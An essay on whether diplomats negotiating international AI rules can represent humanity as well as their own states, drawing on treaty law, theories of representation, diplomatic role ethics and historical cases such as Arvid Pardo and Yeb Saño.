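# Can state delegates represent humanity in AI negotiations?

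## What does it mean for a delegate to represent a nation, or humanity?

Governments have begun to negotiate common rules for artificial intelligence, on matters such as the testing of powerful models and the use of autonomous weapons. They negotiate through state delegates, who are diplomats, ministers or other officials acting in the name of a state. Each delegate works for one government, but the systems under discussion will affect people everywhere, most of whom had no part in choosing that government. Whether a delegate can also act for humanity as a whole depends in large part on how the job ordinarily works.

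### One delegate, from appointment to ratification

A government might send a foreign-ministry official to a conference of a hundred states to help draft a treaty on testing advanced AI models. Her government appoints her and can recall her. American law is unusually explicit about this relationship. *Action by representatives in accordance with Presidential instructions; voting*, a provision of the U.S. Code that dates from 1945, requires the country's representatives at the United Nations to follow the President's instructions "at all times" and cast every vote accordingly. Under a companion provision, *Appointment of additional representatives*, people who sit in the UN's main organs and its disarmament bodies serve at the President's pleasure. Another provision, *Actions and votes of representatives*, imposes the same duty to follow instructions on American representatives at the International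 Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog.

Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) gives an embassy the tasks of representing the state that sends it, protecting the interests of that state and its nationals within the limits of international law, negotiating with the host government, reporting home and promoting friendly relations. It does not list representing humanity. International law restricts how a diplomat may pursue her country's interests, but the state is her only principal, meaning the body she acts for and answers to.

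To sign a treaty, a delegate will need full powers, a document in which her state's competent authority names her as its representative. Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out who must produce one. It lets a delegate accredited to a conference take part in adopting the text without full powers, but gives her no further automatic authority. For treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, the United Nations' *Procedural Information Letter from the Legal Counsel* (2025) requires the document to include the treaty's title, the delegate's name and title, the date and place, and the signature of the head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The United Nations' *Model Instrument of Full Powers* is a single sentence in which one of those three officials authorises a named person to sign "on behalf of the Government of" a named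 state.

Other delegations see a delegate's full powers but usually not her instructions, the directions her government gives her on what to seek, accept and refuse. Several ministries will have argued over these instructions before she leaves. The technology ministry may want light rules for domestic firms, while the defence ministry wants an exemption for its own systems. Once talks begin, the draft changes daily, so the instructions never quite fit it. She sends the new wording home with her advice and waits for her government to approve it. Delegates who say they must consult their capital are sometimes stalling, but often they are telling the truth. On a technical subject that few people at home follow, an experienced delegate partly writes her own instructions, though her government still makes the decision.

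Under Article 9, an international conference by default adopts a treaty's text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the convention, explained this rule in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). Unanimity had once been the general rule, but majority voting had become so common at large conferences that the Commission thought it unrealistic to require unanimity.

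States can choose a different rule, and in AI diplomacy they often choose consensus, under which a meeting adopts a text only if no state formally objects. Consensus requires slightly less of a delegate than unanimity does, since she can stay silent instead of voting yes. It also gives every delegation a veto. A delegate instructed to object must do so, whatever she privately thinks of the text.

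Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state to it. A state must consent separately, sometimes by signature but, for weightier treaties, usually by ratification, the formal step by which it confirms that it will be bound. Between signature and ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The International Law Commission recounted that a sovereign once ratified a treaty merely to confirm that his envoy's powers had been genuine, and had a duty to ratify if they were. During the nineteenth century, governments began using ratification to submit treaties to their parliaments. As a result, people who never attended the conference can now refuse the text a delegate negotiated.

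Suppose a delegate goes beyond her instructions because she thinks the world needs a stricter treaty than her government wants. If the treaty requires ratification, her government can refuse to ratify it, or can ratify it and so approve what she did without authority. If her signature alone binds the state, Article 47 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prevents her government from invalidating its consent on the ground that she ignored a limit on her authority, unless it had told the other negotiating states about that limit beforehand. The International Law Commission wanted governments to be able to rely on an authorised signature, and it noted that states had rarely tried to disown one by citing secret restrictions.

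So a delegate who follows her conscience could, in principle, commit her country to more than it wanted. Governments can prevent this by making a treaty subject to ratification, or by telling a delegate to sign *ad referendum*, which means her signature is provisional until her government confirms it.

Under Article 8, an act by a person with no authority to represent a state has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. In one of the Commission's examples, the American minister to Romania signed two conventions in 1908 without proper authority. He had obtained full powers for one of them by letting Washington believe he was signing a different treaty. In another example, a delegate at Stresa in 1951 signed a convention on the naming of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, though apparently only Norway had authorised him. In both cases, later ratification confirmed the signatures.

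Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers need no full powers, because other states may take their authority for granted. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. Ministers for technology or digital affairs, who often attend AI summits, have no such automatic power to sign a treaty. But any senior minister, unlike a career diplomat, has a hand in setting the national position, and can call the prime minister to try to change instructions that look foolish during the talks. Ministers have often helped to make the position they defend, so they can less easily plead that they were following orders.

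### Bargaining at home and abroad

Even a prime minister has to negotiate an agreement that others at home will accept. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) built a theory around this constraint in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describing international negotiation as a two-level game. The leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and, at the other, with legislators, ministries, industries and unions that each press for a policy that suits them. Robert Strauss, who led American trade negotiations in the 1970s, reported spending as much time bargaining with Congress and domestic interests as with foreign partners.

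The two games connect through ratification, which for Putnam includes informal approval as well as a parliamentary vote. He called the set of agreements that the home side would approve its "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. Say two governments are bargaining over how many days before release a company must let foreign inspectors test a new AI model. One country's legislature will approve anything up to 30 days, and the other's insists on at least 20. Both would ratify any number from 20 to 30. If the first legislature cuts its limit to 15, no agreement is possible, however much the rest of the world would have gained from one. Domestic limits can also help a delegate bargain, because a delegate whose legislature will accept at most 22 days can credibly refuse 28.

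Delegates still do more than relay messages. Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to lift controls on its domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant and let other leaders push him into it. American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports.

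Putnam argued that "the state" should take a plural verb because central decision-makers usually disagree about the national interest. A delegate who represents a nation is presenting the result of a domestic argument that some of her compatriots lost. Sometimes the people who lost hold the views closest to what other countries want, and a summit gives them a second chance.

### Obeying wishes or using judgement

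Political theorists distinguish two kinds of representative. An instructed representative must voice the principal's stated wishes, while a trustee uses her own judgement about what serves the principal. (Theorists usually call an instructed representative a "delegate", which is confusing when the subject is diplomats.) Most state delegates are close to the instructed type, but they have some discretion when their government is uninterested or slow to answer.

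The classic defence of the trustee comes from Edmund Burke, speaking in 1774 as a newly elected member of the British parliament for Bristol. His fellow member had said that voters' instructions should bind their representatives. In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke replied that he owed the voters his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up to their opinion. He also objected that binding instructions put the decision before the discussion, and that the people who decided might be three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments. "Parliament is not a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", he said, because its members deliberate for one nation with one interest rather than plead for separate clients.

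Burke assumed that ambassadors follow instructions, so on his account instructions belong at an international conference. Yet his complaint that instructions leave the decision to people far from the debate fits diplomacy rather well. Delegates may listen to scientists describe a danger from AI while officials who never heard them decide how the country will respond. Whether his case for independent judgement applies to delegates depends on whether their states have anything like one interest, and on many questions about AI they plainly do not.

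The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the modern account of representation. Her simplest definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, is that to represent is to "make present again" someone who is absent. She thought theorists should stop trying to dissolve the tension between obeying people's wishes and exercising judgement. In her view, as the encyclopedia reports it, representatives need freedom to act on their own understanding of people's interests, and people need their preferences to count when they evaluate what their representatives have done. According to *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, a representative acts in the interest of the represented and responds to their wishes, and should never be either an independent expert or a mere commissioner.

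A delegate who acts as a trustee still has a principal, so she is not automatically a trustee for everyone. When a government tells its delegate to use her judgement, it means her judgement about the country's interests. Wider discretion gives her more room to consider foreigners, but she still works for the same principal. Whether she may use that room for humanity's sake is a moral question about her role.

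### Humanity as a principal

Unlike a state, humanity has no government to instruct a delegate, no legislature to ratify what she signs, and no way to dismiss her if she gets its interests wrong. Many of the people with most at stake in advanced AI have not been born. Opinion polls and campaign groups convey what some people want, but nobody can issue full powers on behalf of humanity. Sweden could later confirm the signature made for it on the cheese convention, but humanity has no body that could do the same. Nor can a group of states agree on everyone's behalf, because under Article 34 of the 1969 United Nations convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent.

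Politicians still speak for humanity. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting as someone's agent, which involves two parties (x represents y), from portraying someone, which adds a third term (x represents y *as* z). A minister who tells a summit that humanity demands a treaty portrays humanity as having made a demand. The portrayal may be accurate, but it does not make the minister humanity's agent, and the minister answers to a cabinet at home.

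Burke's view of interests is more promising. Pitkin (1967) showed in *The Concept of Representation* that he treated interests as "unattached", meaning that they are objective facts independent of anyone's opinion. Birmingham elected no members to parliament, but Burke held that Bristol's members represented it anyway, because both towns shared in the trading interest. A delegate might represent humanity in this sense without needing its instructions. If her country has an interest in stopping anyone from using AI to design a pathogen, so does nearly everyone else, and she serves their interest by pressing her own country's case.

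This sort of representation has the same weakness it had for Birmingham, which elected no members and so could not remove one who misjudged its interest or quietly preferred Bristol's when the two diverged. It meets the half of Pitkin's standard that concerns interests but does not ensure responsiveness. It also assumes that someone can say what humanity's interest is.

### Three meanings of the global common good

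The phrase "global common good" means what serves humanity as a whole, and people use it in at least three senses that can conflict.

One sense of the common good is total welfare. In this sense, the better policy is the one with the larger total when everyone's gains and losses are added up. A rule that required rich countries to pay for AI tutors and medical tools in poor ones might qualify, because the gains in poor countries could be much larger than the losses to taxpayers in rich ones.

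Representing humanity could also mean representing the interests that everyone shares. In AI, the obvious example is preventing a catastrophe in which people lose control of a very capable system. Nobody has to give up a basic interest for somebody else's benefit, because the catastrophe would harm everyone. But people who agree on the danger may still disagree about how likely it is and who should bear the burden of avoiding it.

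The last sense is procedural: the common good is whatever emerges when everyone affected has a fair part in deciding. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that when the UN set up its new talks on AI, Secretary-General António Guterres said "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". His claim is about who takes part, so it would hold even if the talks produced a poor agreement. But the seats go to countries, so Tuvalu has the same formal weight as India, which is fair between states and much less obviously fair between people.

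Different senses of serving the common good can conflict, as in the case of a temporary halt to training the largest AI models. The halt might reduce a danger that everyone shares and still lower total welfare, if the danger turned out to be small and the halt delayed useful medicines. A scrupulously fair conference might reject the halt whether or not it would raise total welfare. A delegate who says she is serving the common good could therefore mean that she is reducing a shared danger, raising total welfare, or following a fair process.

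Humanity could be represented in the procedural sense even though it cannot speak for itself. *Political Representation* holds that a national interest arises from the interaction of local representatives, and that representation belongs to the political system more than to any individual in it. By analogy, a conference might represent humanity even though no one attending does. That depends on who is admitted and how the conference turns many positions into one decision.

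### Where governments negotiate about AI

No single body has charge of the subject. The main forums are these:

- The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopts resolutions on AI that are not legally binding.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created by consensus in August 2025, held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026; Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) gives 3–4 May 2027 in New York as the date of the next.
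- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a product of the same resolution, supplies the Dialogue with expert assessments.
- The Security Council, whose five permanent members each hold a veto, debates AI as a matter of international peace and security.
- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, is the home of talks on lethal autonomous weapons.
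- The AI summits, which Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted in turn, bring leaders and ministers together with AI companies and produce voluntary declarations.
- US–China talks put the two leading AI powers in a room without the rest.

The participants who join state delegates vary from one AI meeting to another. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes a session open to governments and accredited companies, academics and campaign groups, but not to individuals attending in a purely personal capacity. States kept military uses of AI out of the Dialogue, as CSIS noted, and prefer to discuss them in security forums.

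Most of these meetings do not produce treaties. A resolution or summit declaration does not require full powers or formal ratification, so delegates can agree to one more easily than to a treaty, and a later government can drop it just as easily. Delegates still need support at Putnam's second table, the domestic one. If a minister endorses a declaration that the legislature and the country's largest AI firms oppose, there may be nobody at home willing to carry it out.

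## Does a diplomat's role forbid putting humanity first?

A delegate whose instructions leave her some discretion can use it to benefit her own country or the world. Whether she may put the world first is a question of role morality, the duties and permissions that come with an office. For example, a defence lawyer may argue for a client she believes guilty, and a doctor must keep secrets that a friend might feel bound to reveal. Many diplomats think their office likewise requires them to put their compatriots first, even when foreigners have more at stake.

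### The case for national loyalty

"Government is an agent, not a principal," wrote Kennan (1985), in *Morality and Foreign Policy*. George Kennan was the American diplomat who had devised the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union. He meant that a government, like an attorney, owes its first duty to the interests of those it represents. It does not owe that duty to the moral impulses that some of its citizens feel. He listed the interests as military security, the integrity of the country's political life and the well-being of its people. Extended to the person at the conference table, the case for national loyalty goes like this:

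1. A government's first duty is to the interests of its own society.
2. A delegate acts for her government, and promised to do so when she took the job.
3. In a democracy, voters can dismiss the government but not the delegate, so the government should make the choices for which voters will hold it to account.
4. Therefore, when the nation's interest and humanity's diverge, the delegate must pursue the nation's.

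Kennan thought the duty to one's own society needed no moral defence, because security and prosperity are necessities of national life and neither good nor bad. Yet he also wrote that anyone who governs assumes it is right for the state to be sovereign and its people secure, which is a moral claim. Crisis Magazine accused him of several confusions about morality in a hostile reply, *Mr. X Abandons Containment* (1986), and this inconsistency could fairly be called one. The necessities also leave governments many choices. Hoffmann (1988) argued in *The Political Ethics of International Relations* that statesmen have choices even about national security, and that a country's values help determine what it counts as its interest.

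Kennan set limits on national loyalty. He said a government would deserve moral reproach if it failed to grant other countries' security the same legitimacy as its own. He also said two dangers should take priority over rivalry with the Soviet Union: any major war among industrial powers, and the ruin of the natural environment. He thought the worst the Soviets could do, short of nuclear war, would be a smaller tragedy than either. National interest was reason enough to act, in his view, but he also asked whether Americans had a moral obligation to be the planet's guardians. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause a disaster on that scale can add it to Kennan's list without leaving his framework. But his argument from national interest doesn't support a delegate who wants her country to pay for medical AI in poor countries without expecting anything in return.

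The delegate's promise carries some weight, because she got her post and her access to secrets by making it, and other people rely on it. But a promise to one person to harm another does not make the harm permissible, so her promise cannot settle what she may do to outsiders. The promise's wording also matters. John Brady Kiesling, who resigned from the American embassy in Athens over the Iraq war, pointed out in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) that American diplomats' oath puts defending the Constitution first and official duties last. That may give a diplomat grounds for defying a minister, but those grounds are still national.

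The objection from democratic accountability is harder to answer. Nobody elected the delegate, and if she replaces the voters' judgement with her own, she makes a decision that belonged to them. But this objection is about who should decide, and voters may well want their government to make sacrifices for foreigners. It has little force against a delegate from a dictatorship, whose government never asked the people what they wanted. And foreigners endangered by a country's AI policy have no vote there.

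### Is a state a club for its members?

Kennan called the duty to one's own society primary, but others treat it as exclusive. *In the national interest* (2009), a chapter by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, calls the view that only the national interest should determine foreign policy the "Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis". Buchanan says many leaders and diplomats explicitly endorse it. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau called the national interest the "one guiding star". Buchanan reads him generously, as allowing other considerations to guide decisions that do not affect the national interest.

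One argument that diplomats must serve only their own citizens starts from the theory that a state is a discretionary association. On this theory, a state exists for its members' mutual advantage, like a club, so its officials should not spend its funds on outsiders. Buchanan attacked the theory in a 1999 article on humanitarian intervention, which is war to protect people in another country from abuse. *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy* (Arvan 2009) sets out Buchanan's argument in steps. If the theory is true, states must aim only at their own citizens' interests. But morality sometimes requires states to intervene abroad for the sake of non-citizens, for example to stop a genocide, so the theory is false.

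Buchanan thinks this view fails even if citizens vote on what their state does. Whether it requires a state to do what is best for its citizens or what they democratically choose, it would let every state in the world legitimately adopt a firm policy of never intervening for foreigners' sake.

Arvan replied that Buchanan had misdescribed the theory's best-known defenders. John Locke held that everyone has a natural duty to preserve the rights of all humankind, including a starving person's right to a share of others' plenty. People who form a state for their own advantage still have that duty. John Rawls, as Arvan reads him, distinguished a state's legitimacy to its members from its legitimacy to everyone else. The second kind requires the state to promote respect for basic human rights everywhere. All of humanity can demand that of a state, though its citizens can demand more, such as a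 fair distribution of income at home.

Arvan saved the association theory by dropping the claim that a state serves only its own members. He and Buchanan therefore agree that a delegate's country may put its own people first but must also consider outsiders. A sceptic can still deny that states must ever fight wars for foreigners, but AI negotiations seldom involve such heavy demands. Mostly, states would have to avoid endangering outsiders, a duty that even a private club has to its neighbours.

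Taxpayers might object to paying for help owed to outsiders. *Justifying Humanitarian Intervention to the People Who Pay For It* (2008) notes that philosophers have given this objection relatively little attention. One answer is that a government does not wrong its citizens by spending their taxes on help they already had a duty to give.

The points above concern what a state owes. A government may have a moral or legal duty to outsiders and still instruct its delegate to ignore that duty. Nothing so far shows that the delegate may override the instruction.

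### An advocate for every side

Kennan's comparison with an attorney suggests another defence of partisanship. A trial may work best when each side has someone arguing only for it, and perhaps a conference does too. If Kenya's delegate argues for Kenya and Japan's for Japan, the result may serve people better than if each tried to guess what was good for the world. This defence has some merit, because delegates know their own countries best and people who claim to know what is good for others are often wrong. A small country would also be badly served if its delegate argued for humanity while all the others argued for their own countries.

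In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Arthur Applbaum (2000) tested defences of this kind. He began with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who was appointed by Louis XVI and later guillotined him. In the opening chapter, *Arguments for Adversaries*, Applbaum asked what could justify a "division of moral labor" in which a partisan ignores good moral reasons because they favour the other side. He found that appeals to the rules of the game, consent and good overall outcomes are all weaker than professionals suppose, and concluded that institutions ordinarily cannot make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. According to Jotwell, an online review of legal scholarship, most of the first philosophers to write on lawyers' ethics agreed that a lawyer must still justify her conduct in ordinary moral terms.

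On Applbaum's approach, a role can excuse partisanship only if the whole practice can be justified to the people it harms. For example, if a defence lawyer humiliates an honest witness in court, someone could tell her that a judge limits what lawyers may ask, that both sides must disclose evidence, and that she would have a lawyer too if the police charged her. She might accept this, and even if she doesn't, it is the right kind of justification.

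An international negotiation has no judge. The nearest replacement is consent, since a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Consent protects a state from unwanted obligations, but it doesn't protect anyone from a bad deal between other states or from the lack of a deal. Suppose two leading AI powers are choosing between two rules for releasing new models. The first rule benefits each of them by 10 and harms the rest of the world by 50. The second benefits each of them by 8 and the rest of the world by 50. Two loyal delegates, each doing her job perfectly, will pick the first rule, for a total of minus 30 instead of plus 66. If the rest of the world had held a veto, its own advocates would have blocked that rule.

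Even among the states in the room, negotiating by consent favours whichever can most easily do without a deal. A scientific panel can check factual claims, a chair can draft a compromise, and a legislature can refuse to ratify. These do parts of a judge's work, but none of them can rule against a strong state that is in the wrong. The advocate's defence is therefore fairly good at a UN meeting where nearly everyone affected has a government present, but poor in talks between the United States and China.

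### Duties shared out among states

Perhaps national loyalty is itself a way of serving humanity. The philosopher Robert Goodin (1988) argued for this view in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* He noted that states treat their own citizens worse than foreigners in some respects. A government may conscript its citizens, but not foreigners living abroad. States also don't treat people as members of a club for mutual benefit, since someone with a severe disability may never contribute as much as she receives and is still a full citizen.

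Goodin explained duties to compatriots as general duties, which everyone owes to everyone, divided among states so that somebody will carry them out. A hospital similarly assigns patients to particular doctors, who favour their own patients, and all the patients do better than if every doctor divided their time equally among them.

On this account, a delegate may favour her compatriots because the arrangement is good for people generally, and she loses that permission where the arrangement fails them. Goodin concluded that refugees and others whom no state protects remain the responsibility of all states, just as a patient whom the hospital forgot to assign to a doctor is still the hospital's patient. A state too poor to look after its people also has a claim on richer states, since giving it that responsibility is of little use if it lacks the means to fulfil it.

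Some problems that AI might cause are no particular government's responsibility. A dangerous model might spread to servers in a dozen countries, or a decision made now might mainly harm people born in 2080. If Goodin is right, every government is responsible for such problems, and a delegate who asks her government to take on a share of the work is serving the purpose that justifies her national loyalty.

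When every state has the same duty, each can leave it to the others, so a treaty needs to divide it up. The world's people were also never assigned to states in the way Goodin describes, since many borders came from conquest. Goodin can answer that he is justifying what the system does now, but then the system has to work reasonably well. Other critics think he misses what people feel they owe their compatriots, which has more to do with a shared life than with efficient administration. Even so, the hospital analogy gives delegates a workable rule of thumb. They should look after their own citizens, as doctors look after their own patients, but should not ignore outsiders whose lives are in danger.

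### How diplomats see it

Sir Brian Barder, Britain's ambassador to Poland in the 1980s, went further than most diplomats in *Diplomacy, Ethics and the National Interest* (2010), arguing that diplomats should seek the greatest good for the greatest number, whatever their nationality. He acknowledged that in practice their own citizens will get some priority. He doubted that ministers who depend on votes would follow this rule, but saw no reason to excuse diplomats from it.

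Barder's example was an African government that wants British aid for a dam. The dam would create thousands of British jobs, but clinics and rural hospitals would save more lives for the same money. The Foreign Office would probably choose the dam, while the aid ministry would probably choose the clinics. He sided with the aid ministry. He disliked a Foreign Office culture in which officials could object to an immoral policy by saying it would fail or be found out, but hardly ever by saying it was wrong.

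In Warsaw, Barder and some other Western ambassadors gave moral support to Solidarity, the banned trade union. He admitted that they were mostly trying to help ordinary Poles, and wondered whether British taxpayers were paying him to do that. But his government encouraged it, so he never had to choose between helping Poles and serving Britain. Barder also quoted Sir John Sawers, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, who told an official inquiry in 2009 that Britain's mission there had promoted "a global system which was in everybody's interest", and denied that it had been advancing national interests. But Britain has a permanent seat on the Security Council and benefits considerably from that system.

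Abba Eban, a former foreign minister of Israel, was less hopeful about serving the world. In *Interest & Conscience in Modern Diplomacy*, Eban (1985) said that people's sense of community had grown from the tribe to the nation and then "got stuck". Still, he thought the conflict between conscience and interest was partly a matter of words, because a nation can usually define its interests in more than one way and use conscience to choose between the definitions. Hoffmann made much the same point about values. This lets a delegate bring her conscience into an argument about national interest, provided some respectable definition of that interest supports her view. Eban's example was that America could define its interests with or without Israel's security as a central part. His conscience favoured the definition that also suited his own country, and a delegate should be suspicious when hers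 is as convenient.

The five Americans who wrote on ethics in The Foreign Service Journal were divided. Three of them, including Kiesling, had resigned in protest and defended dissent. Robert William Dry, a retired officer, put loyalty first. He called departing from official policy "the equivalent of professional suicide", at least for those serving in embassies. But he also reported that Kishan Rana, a retired Indian ambassador, thought loyalties become less clear in multilateral work. Diplomats who negotiate environmental agreements may advance the greater good even where it encroaches on their own country's sovereignty. Dry quoted Hideo Kitahara, a Japanese ambassador, who held that an ambassador must be a patriot who remembers that the world's future depends on an international system that works tolerably well. AI conferences are also multilateral, so the strictest embassy rules may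 not fit them.

### Five ways to act on a conviction

Suppose our delegate at the conference on testing AI models is discussing a clause that would require states to report serious AI accidents to each other within three days. Her government has told her to oppose the clause because the country's largest AI company dislikes it, but she thinks it would make everyone safer.

She stays within her mandate if she argues with her ministry. She can report that an accident hidden abroad could soon harm people at home, and say what other delegations would give in return for her country's support. She can also say that opposing the clause is wrong, the kind of objection Barder wished he could make more often. Edward Marks, another contributor to the American journal, considered frank reporting central to a diplomat's professional ethics, however unwelcome the report. American diplomats can also use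 the Dissent Channel, which the State Department set up in 1971 so that any employee could write to the Secretary of State. The channel has a mixed reputation. Ann Wright, the deputy head of the American embassy in Mongolia, used it in March 2003 to oppose the invasion of Iraq. Richard Haass, who signed the dismissive reply, later revealed that he too had leaned against the war.

Discretion takes her slightly further from her mandate. Barder thought diplomats conducted most daily business without specific instructions. She may have no instructions on whether "accident" covers a failure inside a company's laboratory before the model's release. She can support the wider definition, or bring together two delegations whose drafts are close. Discretion is the easiest way to give weight to humanity, and also to cheat. If she knows perfectly well what her minister would want, the gap in her instructions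 doesn't permit her to ignore it. A decent test is whether she would be willing to describe exactly what she did in her next report.

Suppose her government orders her to tell the conference that the country has had no serious accidents, and she knows of two. She can refuse to read the statement and ask the ministry to send someone else. This leaves the government's policy in place without requiring her to lie. Dry allowed for this when he wrote that a diplomat should carry out a final decision "or step aside and let another do so". Her career may suffer, and someone else will probably read the statement, though a ministry might hesitate to use a text its own expert refuses to read.

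If the AI delegate resigned, she could speak in public, but somebody more obedient would take her seat. Kiesling, Wright and their colleague John Brown all resigned from the American foreign service over Iraq in early 2003, and the war went ahead. Kiesling later regretted not making his resignation more effective, and he advised future dissenters to leave in as large and credible a group as possible. Many of his and Brown's arguments were patriotic. Kiesling's letter, for example, said the policy was incompatible with American interests as well as American values. The AI delegate would probably argue the same way, telling her compatriots how the clause would have protected them.

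A delegate who disobeys her instructions breaks her mandate outright. If the conference works by consensus, she can let through a clause she was told to oppose by staying silent when the chair asks for objections. Diplomats have exceeded their instructions with good results. In 1803, Robert Livingston and James Monroe agreed to buy all of Louisiana, far more land than the US government had sent them to buy. Eban remarked that today they would have to telephone home and would be reprimanded. But the purchase enriched their own country, and their president welcomed it.

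Kiesling cited the Nuremberg trials for the principle that officials must disobey orders that are unlawful in themselves. An order to oppose a reporting clause is clearly not unlawful in that sense. Disobeying it would also cause problems for other countries, which negotiate with a delegate because they assume she speaks for her state. If delegates often followed their consciences instead of their orders, nobody could rely on what they agreed, and treaties meant to benefit everyone would be harder to make. Her government could refuse to ratify the treaty anyway. A response to the ethics articles, which The Foreign Service Journal printed that September, told would-be dissenters to ask, "Could I be mistaken?" Disobedience makes sense only when the harm is grave and nearly certain, the other options have failed, and disobeying would actually prevent the harm. Treaty drafting will rarely meet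 all of those conditions.

### Two delegates who spoke for mankind

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke to a General Assembly committee about the ocean floor for much of the day. He warned that advanced countries would soon be able to mine it and put weapons on it. He proposed a treaty to reserve the seabed outside national jurisdiction for peaceful use, as the common heritage of mankind. An international agency would manage it and spend the proceeds mainly on poor countries. He thought the agency might take in $6 billion a year by 1975.

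Pardo had the support of his government, which had formally asked that August for the item to be added to the Assembly's agenda. The idea was largely his own, and Malta, independent for only three years, gave him plenty of room to develop it. It also suited Malta, which could not mine the deep ocean itself and so stood to gain from a rule that gave everyone a share. Malta later bid to host the new agency.

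The Assembly adopted his principle in 1970 with no votes against. Malta replaced him as ambassador in 1971, after a change of government. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the principle into treaty law and created the International Seabed Authority. But the same convention gave coastal states economic zones reaching 200 nautical miles from shore, which contained most of the accessible offshore oil and gas. Industrial countries secured weaker mining rules in 1994, but the United States still did not join. Forty years after the convention was signed, no company had begun commercial mining in the international area, so the billions Pardo had expected for the poor had not appeared.

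Naderev "Yeb" Saño led the Philippine delegation at the 2013 climate talks in Warsaw, which opened three days after Typhoon Haiyan struck his country. The storm killed more than 6,000 people and wrecked Tacloban, his family's home town. Saño told the conference that he spoke for the dead and the orphaned as well as for his delegation, and he departed from his script to announce that he would fast until a meaningful outcome was in sight. At the previous year's talks in Doha, he had told delegates that their work was not about what "our political masters want" but about what seven billion people demanded of them.

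Saño was asking for what the Philippines wanted, though he sounds as if he had stopped representing it. Its government sought deeper emission cuts from rich countries and help with the damage that climate change causes, and few countries stood to gain more from either. Only the fast was his own idea. The conference created a mechanism for loss and damage, which vulnerable countries had been requesting since long before the typhoon, but it came without a fund. Emission pledges did not improve, and Japan weakened its target during the talks. The Philippines left Saño out of its delegation to the following year's conference, and he left government in 2015.

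Pardo and Saño could speak for mankind without going against their countries' interests, because Malta had no mining industry to protect and the Philippines emitted little and suffered a great deal. In AI negotiations, a delegate from a country without large AI companies is in a similar position. An American or Chinese delegate who made the same kind of speech would be more likely to contradict her instructions.

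## Do states already owe duties to humanity that their delegates must serve?

An American or Chinese delegate could speak up for people outside her country without defying her government if her country already had obligations to them. She would be helping it meet those obligations, as she does when she reminds her ministry of a treaty it has signed. Some international lawyers argue that every state has such obligations because it holds its powers partly on behalf of people outside its borders, a view known as the trusteeship of humanity.

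### Benvenisti's tower block

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti (2013) compared sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. Today, he wrote, it is more like owning a small flat in a tower block with two hundred families, none of whom can move out. A government that changes its own rules can affect the lives of people in other countries who had no say in the change.

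Benvenisti's summary of *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* for the law blog Opinio Juris gives three grounds for thinking governments owe something to foreigners. The first is self-determination. People are supposed to control their lives through their own state, but voting at home gives them little control if foreign governments make many of the decisions that affect them. The second is that all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently from citizens. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps the rest of humanity off its portion owes them an explanation.

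The argument from equal worth bears on Kennan's claim that a government is an agent and must serve its principal. Benvenisti also thinks of governments as agents, but he asks who the principals are. In a passage that the Belfast law professor Christopher McCrudden quotes in *Comment on Eyal Benvenisti, Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, he wrote that excluding anyone from "the set of principals for whom national governments act as agents" requires a justification.

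The duties he draws from this are modest. A government must consider foreigners' interests when making and carrying out policy, and must give the people affected a voice in its decisions. It must accommodate foreigners' interests if it loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. These duties bind legislatures and courts as well as ministries. They hold even if other states do not reciprocate and, as Benvenisti (2011) had already argued, even where no treaty requires them.

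Our delegate's government wants to block the clause that requires AI accidents to be reported within three days, for the sake of its largest AI company. On Benvenisti's account, the government should first find out how the clause would affect foreign hospitals and banks that rely on the company's models, and let them comment. If the company already writes such reports for its insurers, sending copies abroad would cost almost nothing, so the government should agree to the clause. If a hidden accident could lead to a catastrophe in another country, the government should agree even at some expense.

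Benvenisti accepts that governments may have good reasons to put their citizens first, and he does not ask them to count a foreigner's interests as equal to a citizen's. He wants to keep sovereign states rather than hand their authority to global institutions. He also does not propose to redistribute wealth. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he said his aim was to give people a more effective voice, and complained that global taxes for the poor still treat them "as objects rather than as agents". A government could therefore hear every foreign objection to its position on the clause, explain its reasons and still side with the company, as long as the clause had a real cost and no catastrophe was expected.

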